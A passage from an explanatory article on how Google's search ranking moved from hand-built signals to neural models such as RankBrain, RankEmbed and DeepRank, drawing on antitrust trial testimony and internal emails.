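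Designers can prevent this by adding constraints. In 2016, Google researchers led by Maya Gupta described monotonic lattices, which are tables of learned values. A lattice for quality and clicks might assign 0 to a page that is low on both, 0.3 to one that is high only on clicks, 0.6 to one that is high only on quality, and 1 to one that is high on both. The model interpolates between these corners, so a page halfway along both scales gets 0.475. The designer can require during training that raising either signal never lowers the score. An engineer can see that clicks add 0.3 to a low-quality page and 0.4 to a high-quality one. But every extra signal doubles the number of corners, and 16 signals would need 65,536, so a single lattice could not hold all of Google's signals.

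Another Google group later developed additive ranking models, which learn a separate curve for each signal and add up the results, much as the hand-built ranking does. Google Cloud now sells a similar compromise, called *Custom ranking*, to companies that build their own search tools. Customers write a formula that combines signals computed by learned models, and they can adjust its weights themselves or have software search for the best formula. The lattices and additive models came too late to help the ranking team in 2008, but they are evidence against the general claim that learned rankers have to be opaque.

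Norvig came to doubt that looking inside a model was the best way to check it, arguing in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* that a system's outputs are a more useful test of its fairness. Google's raters already tested the outputs of its ranking. Raters can find a broken search this way, but an engineer still has to work out what to change.

### The comparison with Bing

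Kim considered the hand-built approach a big advantage over Bing. According to the notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, he said Microsoft used machine learning to optimize very complex functions, which made it hard to know where to fix a problem. Deep learning had made matters worse. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Does Not Know Its Ranking Signal Weights* partly supports this, reporting that Bing knew which signals it used but not exactly how much each counted.

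Still, a team can repair a system without knowing its weights by adding training data or new features, though this takes time. According to Towards Data Science, most search engines with learned rankers also keep simple manual controls for the worst mistakes. It is unclear from the notes how Kim knew what repairs were like at Microsoft. Nayak, who had never worked there, testified only that he had heard Microsoft used a lot of machine learning.

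Google's approach did better in the company's own tests. Nayak estimated that Google had led Bing by three to four IS points at various times over 19 years, according to the transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He had explained that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower its score by about half a point, so the lead over Bing was six to eight times as large as that loss.

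Both men were helping Google in litigation. By the time of Kim's call, the dispute had turned to whether Google should have to share data with competitors. Kim warned that competitors could use the data to copy signals that had taken years of work, so he had a reason to emphasize how much skill those signals required. The IS score is also Google's own measure, based on Google's guidelines. Google's engineers spent years trying to raise it, while Bing's worked toward different guidelines. Nayak's estimate also covers the years after 2015, so it doesn't measure the hand-built ranking alone.

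Google also had an advantage in its index. When its engineers compared it with Bing's, they found most of Bing's results in Google's index, but a meaningful share of Google's results were missing from Bing's. The gap was wider for rare searches. No ranking method can return a page that the search engine hasn't indexed, and Nayak agreed that this directly affected quality.

Google also had far more users, and so far more clicks to learn from. Nayak played down this advantage, pointing out that Google had cut Navboost's data from 18 months to 13 in 2017 without any meaningful loss of quality. But even 13 months of Google's searches is an enormous amount of data, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a search engine with Bing's much smaller audience would have done.

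## How RankBrain and later neural models entered the ranking

In 2015 Google added RankBrain, its first deep-learning signal, to web ranking and kept the hand-built signals alongside it. Google had already used other kinds of machine learning in search. Nayak testified in the US District Court for the District of Columbia that these included decision trees and other methods. U.S. Department of Justice notes of his 2025 call also mention an early learned model, but the public version omits its name.

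### The launch of RankBrain

RankBrain began as an experiment by Jeff Dean, a leading Google engineer, and his team. Dean told the technology journalist Steven Levy in 2016 that they decided to compute an extra score with a neural network and see whether it was useful. O'Toole (2016) quotes this part of Levy's article in *(Off Topic) Machine learning and the ordering of Google search results*. The score estimated how well a page matched a search, and the team judged the match by whether users clicked on the page. If the score had not helped, Google could have dropped it without changing the rest of the ranking.

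Clark (2015) reported in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* that work on RankBrain started with about five engineers and took about a year. Singhal, whom a former colleague described as biased against machine learning in ranking, approved RankBrain for all of Google's searches in early 2015. The team then grew to dozens of people, and RankBrain went live in April.

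Google first described RankBrain publicly that October, when Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist, spoke to Clark for Bloomberg. Corrado said it handled a "very large fraction" of searches and had become the third most important of Google's hundreds of signals. He also said there was "no learning" in the other signals, which overlooks the fitted curves and decision trees. Dean told Levy the following year that RankBrain was involved in every search, though it probably didn't change the order of results in all of them.

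The meaning of "third" is unclear because neither man explained how Google measured importance. When the judge in the antitrust case asked Nayak where the click signal Navboost stood among Google's signals, he said they were hard to put in order.

Clark also reported a test in which Google's engineers looked at some pages and guessed which one Google's search engine would put first. They were right 70 percent of the time, and RankBrain was right 80 percent of the time. The test therefore measured agreement with Google's ranking, not the quality of the results. A model with a perfect score would have picked the same top pages as the existing search engine, which would not have improved anything. Clark gives neither the number of searches nor the number of pages in each trial, so it is unclear how well random guessing would have done. The Christian Science Monitor nevertheless wrote that Google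 had found RankBrain to be better at ranking web pages.

Google's experiments with switching RankBrain off are better evidence. Corrado said that switching it off would hurt users as much as "forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia". If that is comparable to Nayak's half-point estimate for losing all of Wikipedia, RankBrain added at most half an IS point. Nayak still called it the biggest single improvement to search quality that he could remember, so even a very successful launch may have raised the average only slightly.

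Singhal announced on 3 February 2016 that he would leave Google on 26 February to pursue philanthropy, according to Fortune's *Google's search guru to step down* (2016). John Giannandrea, who had led Google's machine-learning work, succeeded him. MarTech asked whether the change meant the end of humans shaping search results. By then, RankBrain had been live for about ten months.

### How RankBrain scores a page

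A neural network calculates with numbers, so Google first has to turn words into numbers. It does this with embeddings, which Nayak described to the judge (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). Software turns each word into a list of perhaps 128 or 256 numbers, based on which words tend to occur together in a large collection of text. The list for "porpoise" is very close to the list for "dolphin", a little further from the one for "SeaWorld", and far from the one for "Paris".

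RankBrain takes the text of a search and of a page in this form and calculates how relevant the page is. Because similar searches have similar embeddings, whatever the network has learned about one search also affects its scores for others. Suppose many people who typed "cheap hotels in Lisbon" chose a particular page, but nobody has ever typed "inexpensive hotels in Lisbon". Navboost has no past clicks for the second search, but RankBrain can still give the page a high score because the two searches have nearly the same embedding.

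According to Corrado, RankBrain was useful because 15 percent of each day's searches were new to Google. One of his examples was "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" A good result would be a page about apex predators, even if it contained few of the words in the query.

RankBrain depends heavily on clicks. Gary Illyes of Google explained that it uses past searches to predict what users will most likely click on for a new search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gary Illyes* (2019). Google limits the risk of rewarding clickbait by adjusting RankBrain with raters' judgments after training it on searches and clicks, and by balancing its score against page quality and other signals. Nayak agreed under cross-examination that raters' judgments alone could not train the model. Google also has to retrain it regularly, or it would miss new events.

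Nayak described RankBrain as a "straightforward" feedforward network, in which numbers pass from one layer to the next. It launched two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the type of network that today's large language models are built on. Notes of Kim's 2025 call, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, are therefore mistaken, or at least very loosely worded, when they describe RankBrain as based on a large language model.

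### Models that use word order

RankBrain treats a text as a bag of words, ignoring word order. A model that adds up the embeddings of "dog", "bites" and "man", for example, gets the same total for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

A transformer adjusts each word's embedding according to the words around it and learns which of those words matter most. Google's BERT, published in 2018, has up to 24 transformer layers. Nayak illustrated the adjustment with the sentence "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired". The words "was tired" move the embedding of "it" toward "animal". If the sentence ended with "too wide", the embedding would move toward "road".

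Google used BERT to build DeepRank, which Nayak called the largest improvement to search since RankBrain. For the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", an example in DeepRank's launch report, Google had previously returned a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned one about whether a friend or relative can pick up a prescription. This example illustrates the kind of improvement Google wanted, but one success from a launch report can't show how often DeepRank made results worse.

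RankEmbed, which Google launched between RankBrain and DeepRank and later rebuilt with BERT, works differently. It turns the whole search into one embedding and the whole page into another, and then compares them with a dot product:

score = q₁ × d₁ + q₂ × d₂ + … + qₙ × dₙ

Here q is the search's list of numbers and d is the page's. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, the search "fix bike puncture" is (0.8, 0.6). A page about repairing flat bicycle tires is (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.96, even if it never uses the word "puncture". A page about bicycle prices is (0.8, −0.6) and scores 0.28.

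This calculation is so fast that Google can also use RankEmbed to find pages, including relevant ones that don't contain the user's words. Google's *How AI powers great search results* describes a similar process called neural matching. Its example is "insights how to manage a green", a search for management tips based on a personality guide that sorts people by color.

The table compares the three main deep-learning models that Google uses in ranking, as Nayak described them in 2023.

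| Model | Method | Job in the ranking | Search data used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankBrain | Scores search and page from their words, without word order | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages | A few months (initially 13) |
| RankEmbed | Compares one embedding of the search with one of the page | Finds a few extra pages and scores pages | A small percentage of DeepRank's |
| DeepRank | Uses BERT to take account of word order | Adjusts page scores | A little over half of RankBrain's |

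The newer models need less search data because they learn more about language from ordinary text. That helped Google's defense, since the government argued that Google's huge store of user data gave it an advantage. But all three models still learn partly from clicks.

MUM, a language model that Google announced in 2021, has about a thousand times as many parameters as BERT. It is too big and slow to run for every search, so Google uses it to train smaller models. Nayak said these had contributed to about 90 launches in a year. One launch doubled the share of searches by people at risk of suicide that Google detected in seven languages. Google shows these people helpline numbers. Another launch corrected the answer to "can worms have seizures", for which Google had shown a passage about worms causing seizures in people.

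### The argument over replacing the old algorithms

BERT made some Google engineers doubt that the hand-built approach would last. On 26 December 2018, Eric Lehman started an email exchange, *Thought for the holidays* (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2019), by predicting that a deep-learning system would clearly outperform Google's "20-year accumulation" of relevance algorithms. He considered this nearly certain within five years and possible within six months.

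Lehman's main evidence came from web answers, the passages that Google extracts from pages to answer questions. Within weeks, BERT had replaced almost all of the earlier work on web answers, which completely shocked the team. He worried that a competitor, perhaps even a startup, could do the same to web ranking. BERT had also shown that training on raw text could replace much of the feedback that Google collected from users, which threatened one of the company's biggest advantages.

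His prediction covered only relevance, meaning whether a page and a search are about the same thing. He thought machine learning was much less suitable for other parts of ranking. He also opposed an immediate switch, because Google might miss out on years of gains from traditional methods while it waited for a deep model to replace them.

A colleague thought six months was closer to the truth than five years, and wanted the team to examine why it preferred its own "artisinal" ranking to a single deep-learning system like the one Google used for ads. The colleague listed practical reasons for the preference. Engineers needed to make narrow, predictable changes, anticipate errors, work on the system at scale and avoid depending too much on metrics. The colleague argued that Google could look for ways to give a deep model these qualities, instead of only adding deep learning's gains to the existing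 system.

In the emails, one engineer was fairly sure that Navboost alone did better on clicks than the rest of Google's ranking combined, but Google did not replace everything else with Navboost. A model's win on one metric would likewise be a weak reason to discard the other signals.

Google chose to combine the two approaches. In a 2019 presentation, its engineers said they were not turning ranking entirely over to deep learning, because it was "still a black box", and mentioned protections that limited the model's influence. Nayak confirmed in October 2023, nearly five years after Lehman's email, that this was still Google's approach. Google's choice does not settle whether Lehman was right, because he had predicted what a model would be able to do.

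Google also combined them because the models lacked some of the older system's knowledge. According to an internal newsletter, DeepRank could learn language and common sense but had far too little capacity for all the world knowledge behind users' preferences. In 2014, for example, Google had found that people who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer meant a publishing company, while those on phones wanted a pub. A record of past clicks captures that difference, which is hard to work out from the words alone.

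### Where the neural models sit

The judge asked Nayak whether each new model replaced the last or worked on top of it. Nayak replied that Google did not "turn over the ranking as a whole" to these models. Google used their outputs as additional signals and balanced them against each other and against signals such as page quality.

The older parts of the system also choose most of the pages that the neural models score. They use signals such as topicality, links, location and past clicks to cut the retrieved pages to several hundred. RankBrain scores only the final 20 or 30, partly because running it on hundreds would take too much computing power. RankEmbed is the exception, because it can add pages at the retrieval stage.

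This arrangement limits the damage a neural model can do. In an invented example, the older signals give page A a score of 9, page B 8.6 and page C 6, and a neural model adds between 0 and 1 point to each. It gives A 0.2, B 0.9 and C 1. Page B moves into first place with 9.5, ahead of A with 9.2. If the high score for C is a mistake, it does little harm, because C still comes last with 7. But if Google multiplied the neural scores by 5, C would reach 11 and overtake A, at 10. The protection depends on how much weight Google gives the model.

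Engineers can reduce the weight of a bad neural score, but that does not explain the score or correct the model. Google has tried to make the scores easier to understand. According to notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, Google found that it could split DeepRank's output into signals that resembled the traditional ones, and that using both kinds together gave better results. Kim described a system called eDeepRank with a similar purpose, but knew little about its details. Neither set of notes covers how the split works or how much of the model's behavior the resulting signals account for.

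Kim said that almost every signal was still hand-crafted. He did not list RankEmbed as an exception, though Nayak counted it among Google's main deep-learning models. The number of hand-crafted signals is also a poor measure of their combined influence, since a few neural signals could decide the order of many results. Nayak called the neural signals "maybe very powerful".

### The conflict over rare searches

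Nayak's statements about tail queries, which are rare searches, appear to conflict. In 2023 he testified in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that RankEmbed with BERT had helped particularly with these queries, because understanding language matters more when there are few clicks to learn from. But according to the notes of his January 2025 call, RankEmbed could perform poorly on tail queries.

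Both statements could be true if he was making different comparisons. The following explanation is conjecture. In court, Nayak was describing how much RankEmbed improved Google's whole system, while in the call he may have been describing how well it worked by itself. Suppose Google measures result quality on a 100-point scale:

| Type of search | Older signals alone | RankEmbed alone | Both together |
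|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Rare | 50 | 45 | 58 |

In this invented example, RankEmbed adds 8 points on rare searches and 4 on common ones. Yet on its own, it returns worse results for rare searches than the older signals do. This could happen if RankEmbed found some excellent pages that word matching had missed but also returned many irrelevant ones, which the other signals then pushed down.

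Nayak's testimony offers some support for this, because he praised RankEmbed for adding "really great documents" to those Google had already retrieved. The training data may also matter, because Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from one month of searches, which would contain few examples of any particular rare search. In tests outside Google, several models that compared embeddings also did worse than word matching on unfamiliar material.

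Nayak's testimony concerned the version with BERT. The notes refer only to "RankEmbed", so a simpler possibility is that they mean the original. Also, in 2023 a large improvement from language understanding supported Google's argument that user data was not decisive, whereas by 2025 Nayak was discussing what competitors could copy.

### Rebuilding search around language models

By January 2025, Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with large language models in a more prominent role. According to the notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, the rethinking covered how Google finds and ranks pages and presents the results. Computing time was still a constraint, as it had been for MUM.

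In 2023 Google introduced its Search Generative Experience, which used language models to write answers. It was the forerunner of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the ordinary results. AI Mode extends this to a conversation. These products depend on ranking to find pages for the model to draw on, but they also introduce a new kind of error, because the model can misstate the contents of a good page.

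Dean expects language-model search to keep the staged design, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Jeff Dean*. Fast methods would first reduce the web to about 30,000 documents, and more sophisticated ones would narrow these to perhaps 117 for the language model to process in full. The model could then answer as if it had searched the whole web, though it would have processed only a tiny part of it. A page that the early stages missed could not contribute to the answer.

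RankEmbed already has a part in how Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, answers questions. A Google product called FastSearch supplies the app with web pages to base its answers on, and the notes of Nayak's call cite FastSearch as evidence of RankEmbed's quality.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the antitrust case, ordered Google to share the user data used to train RankEmbed with qualified rivals, according to PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*. The final judgment also covers the data behind Glue, which extends Navboost to the other features on a results page. Google appealed, and its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, argued in an affidavit that sharing the data would cause immediate and irreparable harm, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reported. Glue still used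 the previous 13 months of search logs a year after Google's engineers had described rebuilding the system around language models.
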